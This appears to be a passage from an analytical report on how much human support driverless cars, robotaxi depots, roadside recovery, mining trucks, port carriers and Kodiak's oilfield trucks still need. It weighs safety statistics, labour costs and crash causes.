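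These drives were supervised, and in its account of the first 90 cities Wayve doesn't say how often the supervisor took over. One takeover every 10,000 miles would be impressive, but one every ten miles would be little evidence that the model could run a driverless service. The tour shows that the model can drive in an unfamiliar city with a supervisor, but not that it could do so without one.

Local experience still helped. EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI* reports that when Wayve first took its system from Britain to the United States, performance fell, then improved fivefold after training on 100 hours of American driving and matched the British level after 500 hours. Mapping every American city would take far more work. For a single city with 2,000 miles of street, one pass in both directions at 15 mph would take 267 hours.

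Wayve's cars began carrying Uber passengers in London in September 2026 with a licensed driver at the wheel. Nordqvist (2026), in *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London*, reports that the one-year trial is limited to 15 cars. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, says the law requires the driver because the cars run under private hire licences. Britain has had a permit for driverless taxis since May, but Wayve's service does not use it. The driver's presence is therefore weak evidence about what the software can do, though a firm fully confident in its software would have had a reason to apply for the permit.

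### Driverless miles without a detailed map

Tesla has gone further by taking the person out of the car. In July 2026 its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said its cars had driven 380,000 driverless miles without a notable incident, and that this disproved the claim that safe driving needs lidar (laser sensors), radar and detailed maps (Fox Business, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). The total reached one million miles by early September (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*).

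The distance Elluswamy gave was too short to support a claim about serious harm. Human drivers in Waymo's comparison would have had about 1.4 injury crashes over that distance, so it would not be surprising if a car no safer than they are had none.

Tesla's first robotaxi safety report, published in October, gives a better test. It covers 3.1 million miles to 18 October with no injuries, whereas human drivers would be expected to have nine injury crashes over that distance, according to DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), a machine-written news summary. If the count is complete, Tesla's cars almost certainly injure people less often than human drivers would. But a fleet with Waymo's rate of about 0.7 injury crashes per million miles would have roughly a one in eight chance of having none over the same distance, so Tesla could be safer than Waymo, as safe, or somewhat less safe.

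If Tesla's cars drove about 4.4 million driverless miles without an injury crash, their injury-crash rate would be unlikely to be higher than Waymo's. Tesla may have passed that distance already. On 2 December it announced 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not tell whether that total included miles with a supervisor on board.

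Other crash records are less favorable. Fortune (2026) counted 14 crashes in about the first 800,000 miles driven by Tesla's robotaxis, up to January 2026. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, Motorhead (2026), a blog critical of Tesla, interprets federal filings as showing that robotaxi crashes have since risen faster than miles driven, and that remote operators intervened in five cases. Many of the crashes may be minor. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports eight Cybercab crashes in two months. The four in driverless service happened at about 5 mph or less, and the two with injuries happened in tests with a driver.

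Tesla's service is also much smaller. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported more than 200 driverless Teslas in six cities in September, compared with more than 4,000 Waymo cars in 14 cities. Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, reported that Tesla drove 558,000 driverless miles in its best week, while Waymo averaged 3.9 million a week in the spring. In Austin, though, Tesla's best week (438,000 miles) exceeded Waymo's weekly average in the spring (406,000), so Tesla's service there is no longer just a demonstration.

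Millions of driverless miles show that a robotaxi service can run without detailed maps, but not yet that it can match Waymo's safety across as many cities with as little human help. Tesla's operators can drive a stuck car remotely, which Waymo's assistants cannot. If Tesla proves less safe, the lack of detailed maps will be only one possible cause, because its cars also lack lidar. The evidence so far favours the view that detailed maps are a choice, but it doesn't establish how much they improve safety.

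### Who keeps the map current

Even if every driverless car needed a detailed map, people might not have to maintain it, though they have done much of the work so far. Waymo (2020) described staff driving sensor-equipped cars down every street of a new area. The company then turned the data into a map and tested it before sending it to the fleet. Motional relied largely on human annotators to line up the two layers of its map. *Online Mapping for Autonomous Driving* (2025) calls such maps costly and labour-intensive, and says that reliably detecting every local change remains unsolved.

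But a working fleet surveys its streets all day. If Waymo's service area in Austin had 2,000 miles of road (an assumed figure), then at 406,000 miles a week, a car would pass the average point about once every 50 minutes. Each car could compare what it senses with the map and upload any difference. Software could combine the reports, update the map and send it to every car. Cars would pass quiet streets less often, but fewer cars would need those updates.

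The hard part is telling a real change from a mistake. If each passing car wrongly reports a closed lane 1% of the time, and the errors are independent, three cars will all be wrong once in a million times. Waiting for three reports would take about 100 minutes after the first, and each car arriving in that time would have to handle the closure without help from the map. The errors won't always be independent, since a lorry parked all night might look like a closure to every car that passes.

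Wrongly marking a lane as closed causes a short detour, but wrongly marking one as open could send a car towards a road crew. A firm could therefore let software close a lane after a single report, but reopen it only after a person approves or a car drives past slowly to check.

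## Whether depots and roadside recovery can run without human hands

Better software could take over much of the advising and map-making, but it can't plug in a charging cable or lift a car with a broken axle. For now, people do most of the physical work at the depot and the roadside.

### A robotaxi at the depot

Waymo has several unmarked depots in the San Francisco Bay Area for its nearly 1,000 cars there, and the largest can service hundreds of them, according to Business Insider's *Take a look inside Waymo's largest robotaxi depot* (2026). Reist (2026), in *Cleaning Up Poop*, interviewed a contractor who had worked at depots across San Francisco. According to *Read This*, The A.V. Club's summary of the interview, the outsourcing firm Transdev manages the depot and the job pays $29 an hour. Workers copy each car's recorded data into storage and clean up what passengers leave behind.

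King (2026), in *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare*, argues that optimistic calculations about driverless taxis largely leave out the people who clean and maintain the cars. Suppose 70 depot workers look after 250 cars, each working 40 hours a week. At $29 an hour, their wages come to about $81,000 a week. If the cars drive as far as Waymo's did in February 2026, that is 24 cents a mile, four times the estimate for remote assistance. With only 20 workers, it would still be about seven cents. On these assumptions, a firm has more to gain from automating the depot than from automating remote assistance, and it can't move the depot to a country with lower wages.

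Machines already exist for many of these tasks, and for the work on trucks between runs:

| Task | Who usually does it now | Machine alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Charging | Depot worker | Battery-swap stations in commercial use, wireless pads on trial |
| Cabin cleaning | Depot worker | Robot arm, demonstrated in 2024 |
| Sensor washing | The car, with help from a worker | Jets and wipers in commercial use |
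| Sensor calibration | Technician | Software for the measurements |
| Tyre and body inspection | Mechanic | Camera gates in commercial use |
| Tyre changing | Mechanic | Robots tried in a few tyre shops |
| Coupling a trailer | Driver or yard worker | Automatic couplings on sale |
| Unloading boxes | Warehouse worker | Robots in commercial use |
| Crash repair | Mechanic | Factory robots for single steps |

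### Plugging in

Battery swapping is the clearest evidence that charging doesn't require human hands. The Chinese carmaker Nio runs thousands of stations where a machine unbolts a car's empty battery from below and fits a full one in about three minutes. A robotaxi firm could do the same only with cars designed for battery swapping.

Wireless charging needs less redesign. In 2022 Volvo began a three-year test in Gothenburg with taxis that charged at more than 40 kilowatts while parked over a pad in the ground. At 40 kilowatts, a 90 kilowatt-hour battery would take about 80 minutes to charge from 20% to 80%. Jaguar agreed in 2020 to supply 25 I-Paces, the model Waymo uses, for a similar scheme in Oslo. Tesla said in 2024 that its Cybercab would charge this way.

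Firms still pay people to plug in cars because the job takes so little time. Suppose a machine costs K and replaces a worker at one charger. If the charger handles n cars a day, each taking t hours of labour at a wage of w, the machine pays for itself after this many years:

K / (365 × n × t × w)

Whether a robot arm for plugging in cars is worth buying depends heavily on how many sessions each charger handles per day. Platform Aeronaut, a website that compiles the reports robotaxi firms send to California, lists 36 chargers and 4,400 charging sessions for Zoox's driverless cars from April to June 2026, or about 1.3 sessions per charger per day. If plugging in and unplugging take two minutes in total, the labor for each session costs 97 cents at $29 an hour. At Zoox's rate of use, a $20,000 robot arm (an assumed price) at each charger would take 42 years to pay for itself. At 20 sessions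 per charger per day, it would take less than three years.

Automating one task also saves money only if the depot can then employ fewer people. In the example of 250 cars, if each charges twice a day, plugging them in takes about 117 hours a week, or three of the 70 jobs. The depot would still need the other workers to clean and inspect, and somebody free to deal with surprises. Reist's interviewee described the workers as "hired for our capacity to do labor and not for our labor itself", and a machine that can do only one job can't easily replace that capacity.

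The wage evidence is less clear. The $29 an hour in San Francisco is about 60% more than ZipRecruiter's national average for Waymo jobs, yet people still do the work there. The payback calculations suggest that $29 an hour is too low to justify the machines at many depots, though it could instead be that the machines aren't good enough. Comparing staff per car in high-wage and low-wage cities would help show which explanation is right, if the depots were otherwise alike.

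### Cleaning up after passengers

At Tesla's shareholder meeting in December 2026, Musk said that passengers sometimes do "unspeakable things" in Cybercabs and that bodily fluids had ended up on the seats. The cars have no driver to discourage this. Pappas quotes him as saying that Tesla would have to make the seats easy to clean.

Two years earlier, Tesla had shown a video of a robot arm vacuuming a Cybercab's seat and wiping its screen. Such an arm is well suited to removing crumbs from a flat seat, since the cabin is always the same shape. Vomit in a seat-belt buckle is much harder to clean, because the arm has to find all of it, choose a method and check that the smell has gone. Musk's remarks don't show that the arm failed, but seats that wipe clean would make cleaning easier for a person or a machine.

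Cleaning by hand is also cheap. Suppose one ride in 1,000 leaves a mess that takes half an hour to clean. At $29 an hour, that adds about 1.5 cents to the average cost of a ride. Platform Aeronaut counts about 1.35 million Waymo trips in California in June 2026, so the statewide bill for that month would be about $20,000, plus the income lost while the cars were out of service.

Robotaxis need this kind of cleaning only because they carry passengers. A driverless van carrying parcels wouldn't need it, nor would any fleet in a world without people. Passengers are also the only reason someone has to return lost phones or close doors left open, and Zoox's motorised doors already close without help. The amount of cleaning robotaxis need therefore doesn't show whether machines can haul goods without people.

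### Sensors, brakes and tyres

Driverless vehicles need clean sensors even when they carry no passengers. Many use small wipers or jets of air and fluid to clear off rain and road spray between depot visits, and workers remove any dirt that these miss.

Sensors also have to be calibrated, which means finding the exact position and angle of each one so that their readings line up. A camera that is half a degree out would place a cyclist 300 feet away about 2.6 feet to one side, perhaps in the car's lane when the cyclist is at the kerb. Technicians usually point the sensors at targets in known positions, and software works out the correction. Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, gave calibration as an example of work that people will still do (Burleigh, 2026, *Waymo co-CEO insists its robotaxis aren’t eliminating human jobs*). The calculation needs no human judgement, but somebody has to replace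 a cracked sensor or straighten a bent mount.

Inspection is closer to full automation. In 2023 Amazon began installing gates at its delivery depots that photograph a van's tyres, body and underside as it rolls through at about 5 mph, and software flags damage within seconds. A camera can't measure everything inside a brake, but rollers under the wheels can test braking force, and sensors in the car can report worn pads. A robotaxi could drive through such a gate on every depot visit, but German law would still require qualified people to be responsible for the checks.

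Finding a worn tyre is much easier than changing it. The American start-up RoboTire put robots into a few tyre shops in the early 2020s and said they could change a set of four in 23 minutes, compared with about an hour for a mechanic. But a depot has little of this work. A Waymo car drives about 69,000 miles a year, so it needs about two sets a year if each lasts 35,000 miles. Mechanics at a depot with 250 cars would spend about 500 hours a year changing tyres, which costs $14,500 at $29 an hour. Saving that amount would hardly pay for a large industrial robot, even one that never needed an attendant.

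### A truck between runs

A driverless truck on a fixed freight route needs people mainly at its terminals. A diesel truck can go 1,000 miles or more between fills, so terminal staff can refuel it and inspect the tyres, brakes, lights and load before it leaves.

The Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance, an association of North American truck inspectors and companies, set up an inspection programme for driverless trucks in 2022. A specially trained person inspects the truck and trailer before departure and every 24 hours on longer runs. The truck then reports its condition electronically, so police don't have to stop it for a routine check. If an inspection takes an hour of a $40-an-hour worker's time and the truck covers 1,000 miles a day, the inspection costs four cents a mile. That is a small part of the cost of a driver, so firms have little reason to press for automated inspections.

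To couple a trailer, the driver or driving system reverses the truck until a pin on the trailer locks into the truck's coupling plate. Somebody then connects the air hoses for the brakes and the electrical cable, winds up the trailer's legs and checks that the lock has held. The German supplier JOST sells a coupling that does all this automatically, but the trailer must have matching parts. That is easy for a firm that owns all its trailers but difficult for one that hauls trailers belonging to hundreds of customers. Outrider, an American firm that automates freight yards, instead built a robot arm that connects the hoses on ordinary trailers.

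Robots can also unload some trailers. The logistics company DHL has used Boston Dynamics' Stretch, a wheeled robot with a single arm and suction cups, in its American warehouses since 2023. DHL put its speed at up to 700 boxes an hour. At that rate, unloading a trailer with 2,000 loose boxes takes just under three hours. In 2025 the company agreed to buy 1,000 more, which suggests that the robots did not need constant human help. However, suction cups are well suited to boxes but not to sofas or burst sacks.

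So machines exist for most of what a truck needs at a terminal, at least on a route with standard trailers and boxed goods. Repairs are the main exception. Interiano describes a programme that Aurora launched with On the Road Garage, a Dallas training group, to teach people diagnostics, sensor calibration and vehicle repair. Aurora evidently expects to need technicians for some years, but it would train them whether or not it thought the need was permanent.

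### Fetching a vehicle from the road

At a depot, every car stops in a marked bay under good lighting, but roadside crews have to work wherever a vehicle stops, and the vehicle is sometimes on fire. Motional told Markey in a letter that when remote staff can't resolve a problem, it may send nearby field staff to the car, which stays where it is until they arrive.

Waiting for roadside recovery can be dangerous for other people. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a Waymo that sat on a highway on-ramp for 45 minutes until a truck could tow it, while other cars swerved to avoid it. So a firm has to consider how quickly help arrives as well as how much it costs.

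Public figures for tows per mile are hard to find. California requires robotaxi firms to report stoppage events, in which a car stops for two minutes or more and can't proceed without outside help. But Waymo and Zoox have claimed confidentiality for parts of their reports, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting* page. Rudin and colleagues propose ten measures for judging operations centres, including the number of vehicle recovery events and the time taken to respond to a stopped vehicle. Those two measures would fill much of the gap if firms published them.

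Zoox's filings for April to June 2026 contain 1,606 stoppage records over about 181,000 miles, or one every 113 miles. Cars with a safety driver on board account for 671 of them. Platform Aeronaut does not show how the stops ended, and most may have needed only remote advice or a short wait. If 4% needed someone at the scene, Zoox would have sent people out once every 2,800 miles. At $80 a visit, the most a gig worker can earn for towing a Waymo, that would cost about three cents a mile. If only 0.4% did, the visits would have been 28,000 miles apart and cost about 0.3 cents a mile.

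Even at the lower rate, a large fleet would keep crews busy. Waymo's cars drove about 9 million miles in California in June 2026. They would have needed about 320 visits that month at a rate of one every 28,000 miles, or about 3,200 at one every 2,800 miles.

During the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, an exceptional day, Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm, and people retrieved fewer than 64 of them, including some that had parked out of the way. Waymo knows of two cars that emergency workers moved themselves. A filing by the city's transport agency (SFMTA) and emergency services cites three events in which driverless cars directly affected the fire department's response. Waymo began calling cars back to the depot at about 3 pm, well before it suspended the service. Its facilities also lost power, which would have been a problem for an automated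 depot too.

### Flat batteries on the Fourth of July

Dozens of Waymos became stranded in San Francisco on 4 July 2026, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Crowds had gathered to watch fireworks launched from the Golden Gate Bridge, which was closed. Traffic hardly moved, and many people lost phone service. More than 30 of the Waymos got stuck in the only parking area for the show and blocked it for hours, KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026) reports.

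Some Waymo robotaxis ran out of charge on July 4, and crews had to tow them. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) also describes a car that caught fire after driving over a lit firework. The accounts mention only "some" or "several" flat batteries, so we can't calculate a rate from them.

A driverless car uses power even when it isn't moving, because its computers and sensors stay on. If these and the air conditioning draw three kilowatts (an assumed figure), a car with 20% of a 90 kilowatt-hour battery left will be flat in six hours. Waymo could prevent many flat batteries with software, by sending cars to charge before a big event or by shutting down most of the electronics in a parked car. It could also keep cars away from the fireworks. The flat batteries that night are therefore weak evidence of a deep constraint, even though people had to remove the cars.

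Koopman told ABC7 San Francisco that Waymo has too few remote assistants to free 100 cars at once, the same weakness that the blackout had exposed. The problem is worse for towing, because a remote assistant can switch between cars in seconds, while a tow truck has to get through the same traffic that trapped them. A firm that has only enough tow crews for an ordinary day will be short of them whenever many cars fail at once.

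San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, responded by asking the state for tougher rules. His proposal would require firms to show that they can quickly remove disabled vehicles from traffic lanes, according to EVwire. Such a rule would give firms more reason to avoid slow recoveries without requiring that people do the work, so firms could comply by adding crews, reducing breakdowns or using recovery machines.

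A driverless recovery vehicle might be able to collect an undamaged car with a flat battery. From 2019, robots made by the French firm Stanley Robotics parked travellers' cars at Lyon airport by sliding underneath and lifting them by the wheels, and a recovery vehicle could carry a similar robot. But the robots at Lyon worked on smooth ground with cars that rolled normally. After a crash, a wheel may be jammed or missing, the car may be leaning against a tree, and a damaged battery may catch fire when moved. A recovery machine has to physically handle these long-tail cases as well as recognise them.

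### Repair work and general-purpose robots

Robots are already very good at repeating a physical task in a prepared place. Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, reported in November 2025 that its machines had loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts at a BMW factory in South Carolina over 11 months. The parts arrived in much the same position each time, and the robots did the same job with each one.

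Repairing a crashed car is different because no two crashes leave the same damage. A mechanic might have to cut away a bent panel, free a rusted bolt, find a broken wire by touch and decide whether a bracket is still straight enough to use. The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge gives some idea of how robots cope with that sort of variety. Robot-control systems attempted 50 long household tasks in a realistic simulator, and the winning entry scored 26%, with credit for partly finished tasks. Household chores aren't car repair, and AI is improving so quickly that the best systems of December 2026 may do much better. But the winning score was far below what a garage needs.

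Long jobs are hard because errors accumulate. If a repair has 20 steps and a robot completes each one correctly 98% of the time, it finishes the whole job without a mistake only 67% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 98% of the time. A robot that notices its mistakes and tries again, as human mechanics do, can manage with a lower rate per step, but trying again doesn't fix some mistakes, such as drilling through a battery.

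In 2025, the need for human mechanics looked like a deep constraint, because firms could not buy a robot capable of varied repair work at any price. That constraint may not be permanent. Nothing in the work requires a human body, and robots that learn general skills from many kinds of work could improve without any robotaxi firm paying for the research. Using people for charging and inspection looks much more like a design choice, because suitable machines are already in service and depots don't use more of them only because wages are low enough to make people the cheaper option.

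A firm could also reduce the need for skilled repair by building cars from a few large modules, which a simple machine could swap as Nio's stations swap batteries. It could even scrap any car that its machines couldn't repair. Tesla has offered the Cybercab to private buyers for $29,990. If one lasted 300,000 miles, its purchase price would come to about 10 cents a mile. If it had to be scrapped after 100,000 miles, that would rise to about 30 cents, which is expensive but not ruinous. The firm would still need a way to drag wrecks off the road and a factory that kept building replacements.

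## What driverless trucks on closed sites show

Some driverless vehicles work where the public can't go, such as open-pit mines, container ports and private oilfield roads. If driving is hard because of other road users, vehicles on these sites should need far less human support than robotaxis. Some were running without drivers long before the first robotaxi service, but people still maintain the vehicles and the ground they run on.

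### Races across an empty desert

In 2004, driverless vehicles could not complete a long route even without public traffic. That year DARPA, the American military's research agency, offered $1 million for the fastest driverless crossing of a 142-mile course in the Mojave Desert. Each team received the route as a list of coordinates shortly before the start. None of the fifteen vehicles that set off finished. The best, a Humvee from Carnegie Mellon University, got stuck after a little over seven miles.

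In October 2005 five vehicles completed a different desert course of 132 miles. Stanford University's car won in just under seven hours, at an average of 19 mph. Its lasers detected drivable ground close ahead, and its software used that ground to learn how to recognise drivable ground further away in camera images. The Humvee that had got stuck in 2004 came second. A human driver could have taken it across the desert in either year, so in 2004 it mainly lacked the ability to sense the track and choose where to steer. The change of course may also have helped.

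DARPA added traffic in November 2007, on the streets of a disused air base in California. Eleven driverless vehicles had to follow the state's traffic rules while sharing the streets with one another and several dozen cars with human drivers. Six finished, although two of the driverless cars collided at low speed. The course was much easier than city driving because speed limits were low and there were no pedestrians. Still, the best teams went from an empty desert to simple traffic in only two years, so the same progress in sensing and software seems to have helped with both.

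### Eighteen years of driverless mining trucks

The mining company Rio Tinto began testing driverless trucks in 2008 in the Pilbara, a remote region of Western Australia. The BBC's *Up close with the 300 tonne driverless trucks* reports that the company has more than 360 there, about 84% of its trucks in the region.

The trucks follow set courses by satellite positioning. According to Rio Tinto's *Automation*, the system that runs them tracks the location, speed and direction of every vehicle at all times. A staff car can enter the driverless zone only if it carries accurate positioning equipment and a controller confirms by radio that it is visible to the system. The trucks then slow down or stop to keep clear of it. So the trucks share the mine with other vehicles but don't have to work out where they are. Lasers and radar check for other obstacles, such as a rock that has fallen off another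 truck, and the truck stops if they detect one.

These trucks produce more than crewed ones. Rio Tinto estimated that in 2017 each driverless truck worked about 700 hours more than a conventional one, and that loading and hauling cost about 15% less per unit. Assuming a crewed truck works 5,500 hours a year, 700 extra hours is a gain of 13%. Most of the advantage could therefore come from working through breaks and shift changes, with little or none from better driving.

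Driverless trucks have a long record on closed sites. MQ World reports that 300 Komatsu trucks owned by Rio Tinto had moved 4.8 billion tonnes in 8.9 million hours. That is about 540 tonnes per truck per hour, or nearly two full loads.

Other firms have had similar success. Fortescue has used driverless trucks since 2012, and in March 2026 Caterpillar (2026) announced a renewed agreement covering three Fortescue mines. At BHP's Jimblebar mine, the rate of incidents involving haul trucks fell by more than 90% over the four years that spanned the introduction of driverless trucks, according to *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (2024), a University of Queensland white paper. Other changes at the mine may have contributed.

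Most driverless mining trucks are now in China. GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) counts 5,684 worldwide in July 2026, including 3,843 in China. Two years earlier, China had 562, according to Mining Technology. The 2026 count includes trucks that are ready to run without a driver but may not yet do so. Even so, one Chinese supplier, CiDi, has shipped more than 1,900 (Gonzalez, 2026, *CiDi reports 1,900 autonomous mining trucks shipped as deployment scales*).

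At the Yimin coal mine in Inner Mongolia, 100 driverless electric trucks started work in May 2025. The mine's director told China Daily (2025) that each truck is 20% more efficient at transport than manual operation and keeps running at −40°C. According to Mining Technology, the trucks depend on a mobile network that the operator built to cover almost 200 km of routes, dumping areas and battery-exchange zones.

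### Who still works at the mine

Rio Tinto's controllers work in Perth, about 1,500 km from the mines, and there is roughly one for every 25 trucks. Waymo has one assistant for every 43 cars, so Rio Tinto uses more staff per vehicle even though its mines are closed to the public. But its controllers also coordinate whole fleets and keep track of the staff who enter the driverless zones.

About 400 people are on site at any time at Greater Nammuldi, a group of three Rio Tinto mines with just over 50 driverless trucks. Not all of them support the trucks, because a mine also has to dig and process ore. But the trucks depend directly on mechanics to service them and on crews to maintain the roads. A loaded truck weighs roughly 500 tonnes and wears down the road, so graders have to keep levelling it. Water carts damp down the dust. Caterpillar's plans for Gudai-Darri, another Rio Tinto mine, included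 graders, dozers, loaders and water carts alongside the 20 driverless trucks.

The Pilbara is a good place to test whether firms keep people because they are cheap. Workers there are very expensive because they fly in for several days at a time and the company houses and feeds them. A truck that runs around the clock needs about four drivers. At an assumed $150,000 a year each, including travel and lodging, they would cost $600,000 per truck. Keeping one controller on duty around the clock would cost the same, but that controller covers 25 trucks, so the cost is $24,000 per truck. Rio Tinto therefore had a strong reason to remove the drivers but has a much weaker one to remove the last controllers.

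High wages also gave it a reason to replace mechanics and road crews, who have to be on site, yet it still employs them eighteen years after the first trials. Low wages can't explain this, as they might at a San Francisco depot, which suggests that suitable machines have been hard to build. But a single investment in driving software replaced far more labour, because hundreds of drivers did nearly the same job, while mechanics do many different ones.

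Road upkeep may be automated next. Rio Tinto is testing a driverless water cart and watching Komatsu and Caterpillar develop driverless excavators, loaders and dozers. If these machines work, a mine could maintain its roads just as well with far fewer people.

### Container carriers at ports

Ports adopted driverless vehicles before mines did. In 1993 a terminal in Rotterdam began using driverless carriers to move containers between the quay and the storage yard, and one in Hamburg followed in 2002. The carriers find their position from transponders in the ground, and a central computer plans their trips. Fences keep people out, and if a carrier breaks down, staff close off part of the yard before a mechanic walks in. People also control some of the cranes remotely and fasten containers to the ships.

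Automation has not brought ports the gains in output that mines report. In 2018 the consultancy McKinsey found that it had cut ports' operating costs by 15–35% but also reduced their productivity by 7–15%. The carriers may not be the cause, because a slow crane holds up every carrier waiting for it. Ports are evidence that a machine can do this kind of driving for decades, but they provide little evidence about rougher places because their ground is flat and the routes are known.

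### Kodiak's trucks in the Permian Basin

The American developer Kodiak AI runs driverless trucks in less orderly surroundings. They carry sand for Atlas Energy Solutions to oil and gas wells in the Permian Basin, a region of west Texas and New Mexico. Trucking Dive dates the first delivery without a safety driver to May 2024. The truck drove 21 miles over private lease roads from a depot to a well, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak and Atlas Energy Solutions Ink Autonomous Truck Deal*. Atlas began using its own trucks that December.

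The fleet has grown quickly since:

| Date | Driverless trucks | Total paid driverless hours |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 20 | 10,700 |
| End of June 2026 | Not published | 40,000 |
| End of September 2026 | 37 | About 58,000 |

The first row comes from Kodiak AI, the second from a company interview in FleetOwner's *40,000 driverless hours and counting*, and the third from CFi.CN's *Kodiak安全报告更新 2026推IKEA无人高速货运* (2026), a Chinese news summary of Kodiak's latest safety report. IMPO's *Atlas Energy to Quadruple Its Frac Sand-Hauling Autonomous Truck Fleet* reports that Atlas plans to have 100 trucks by mid-2027.

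On an earnings call, Kodiak compared its first 10,700 hours to about 700,000 miles at a highway speed of 65 mph, according to AllMind's *KDK Q4 2025 Earnings Call*. The trucks probably drove much less than that. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Atlas Expands Kodiak Driverless Truck Fleet in Permian Basin* gives about 7,000 deliveries for 450,000 tons of sand, or 64 tons each. At that load, the 750,000 tons hauled by the end of June would have taken about 11,700 deliveries, at 3.4 hours each. If a typical round trip is 42 miles, twice the length of the first delivery, the trucks averaged about 12 mph, including any time spent loading and waiting. At that speed, they would cover about 130,000 miles in 10,700 hours.

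People still support the trucks. Kodiak's support base in Odessa, Texas, had 12 employees in early 2025 and was due to have 20 by the end of March, according to EVMagz. Atlas had only ten driverless trucks in September 2025, so at first the base had more employees than trucks. The base probably has fewer employees per truck now, but Kodiak hasn't published the ratio. Kodiak told investors on the same call that the trucks run safely "without continuous remote monitoring", which doesn't rule out remote staff helping when a truck signals for help.

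### Two and a half years later, the highway

Kodiak published its new safety report on 1 December 2026, while it was still preparing its first highway runs with no one in the cab. The trucks will carry freight for IKEA on Interstate 45 between Dallas and Houston, and the runs should begin by the end of the year. Kodiak won't start them until it completes its safety case, the documented argument that the trucks are safe enough. It scored the safety case as 84% complete in February, 93% in September, according to Kodiak AI (2026), and 99% at the end of October.

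By September, Kodiak's trucks were completing the Dallas–Houston run without the safety observer taking control, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026). So the software could usually drive the route, but Kodiak still needed enough evidence that it would handle rare events, which takes longer to collect than a series of clean runs.

Public traffic and speed both help explain the gap of two and a half years. If a loaded truck brakes at 0.3 g, it needs about 45 feet to stop from 20 mph and 470 feet from 65 mph. On the highway, it must therefore detect an obstacle about ten times as far away, even if the road is otherwise empty. A mistake at that speed also does far more damage.

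Business strategy also explains part of the delay. Kodiak's founder, Don Burnette, described the oilfield as a faster way to earn revenue than long-haul trucking. Aurora concentrated on the highway and made its first driverless runs on the same route in spring 2025. The delay between Kodiak's two services is therefore a poor measure of how much harder public roads are.

### Absent traffic or good roads?

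Closed sites differ from public roads in at least two ways at once. They keep the public out, and most also give the vehicle a prepared route that people maintain for it:

| | Public absent | Public present |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared, maintained route | Mines and ports, in service for many years | City streets, where Waymo has 4,000 cars |
| Rough or changing route | Desert race of 2005, with five finishers; Permian lease roads | No large driverless service |

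A firm that opens a driverless mine keeps the public out, but it also chooses the routes, levels the surface and fits every vehicle with a positioning device. Any of these other measures might explain much of the mine's success, so that success is not strong evidence that empty roads are easier for driverless trucks.

There is some evidence that both other people and the road surface matter. Rio Tinto's trucks can go faster when fewer crewed machines are nearby, so people slow them down even when the system knows where those people are. During the BBC's visit to Greater Nammuldi, rough roads alone stopped a couple of trucks. Robin Burgess-Limerick, who studies human factors in mining at the University of Queensland, told the BBC that driverless trucks have lost traction on wet roads and need to get better at detecting moisture.

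Kodiak's trucks suggest that some of the preparation is optional, because they work in changing terrain where no high-definition maps exist. The roads they use are more like unmanaged roads than a mine's are, though oil companies still need them to be passable for their own crews.

A mining company could separate the two effects by leaving one haul road ungraded for a few months, keeping crewed vehicles off it and counting how often the driverless trucks stopped. But it would have little commercial reason to try, because one grader can maintain a road for dozens of trucks, and each truck that stops delays up to 300 tonnes of rock.

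## Whether roads emptied of people would be easier for an AI

If everyone disappeared, an AI moving goods along a public highway would meet no cyclists, police officers or speeding drivers, but no crews would maintain the road or clear a fallen tree. Whether the driving would be easier depends on how many of today's problems people cause and how quickly the others would get worse without upkeep. Driverless trucks in mines don't settle this, because people still maintain the roads there.

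### Who causes the crashes

Crash records suggest that people cause most of the serious crashes involving Waymos. Understanding AI's *Human drivers are to blame for most serious Waymo collisions* covers the 25 Waymo crashes up to June 2024 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. Human drivers rear-ended the Waymo in 17 of them and ran a red light before hitting it in three more. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* attributes 34 of the next 38 serious crashes, up to February 2025, mostly or entirely to others. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault* does the same for 37 of the 45 that followed. Understanding AI found that somebody else hit the Waymo in 72 of another 78, up to March 2026. Together, these account for 163 of the 186 crashes, or 88%.

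Even when a Waymo is at fault, a crash usually involves another person. Of the latest 123 crashes, only one would have happened to an empty car on an empty road. That was in May 2025, when the front left wheel came off a Waymo in Austin and the car skidded to a stop. In Phoenix, a cat and a dog each made a Waymo brake, but the serious crashes happened when human drivers behind the Waymos failed to stop.

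This measure is bound to give a high figure, because a crash with nobody in or near the car injures nobody. It also leaves out cars that get stuck. In October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo that was not ready for freeways onto US 101, where it stopped in the right-hand lane. An SUV trying to get round it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. On an empty freeway there would have been no crash, but the Waymo would still have needed help.

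### Why safety drivers take over

Takeovers, in which a safety driver takes control from the system, can involve milder problems than crashes do. Zhang, Yang and Zhou (2021), in *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline*, sorted the causes of 9,511 takeovers that firms reported to California between 2014 and 2020. They attributed 76% to the car's own system, 338 to other drivers and 223 to the environment. Other drivers therefore caused 60% of the takeovers attributed to either other drivers or the environment.

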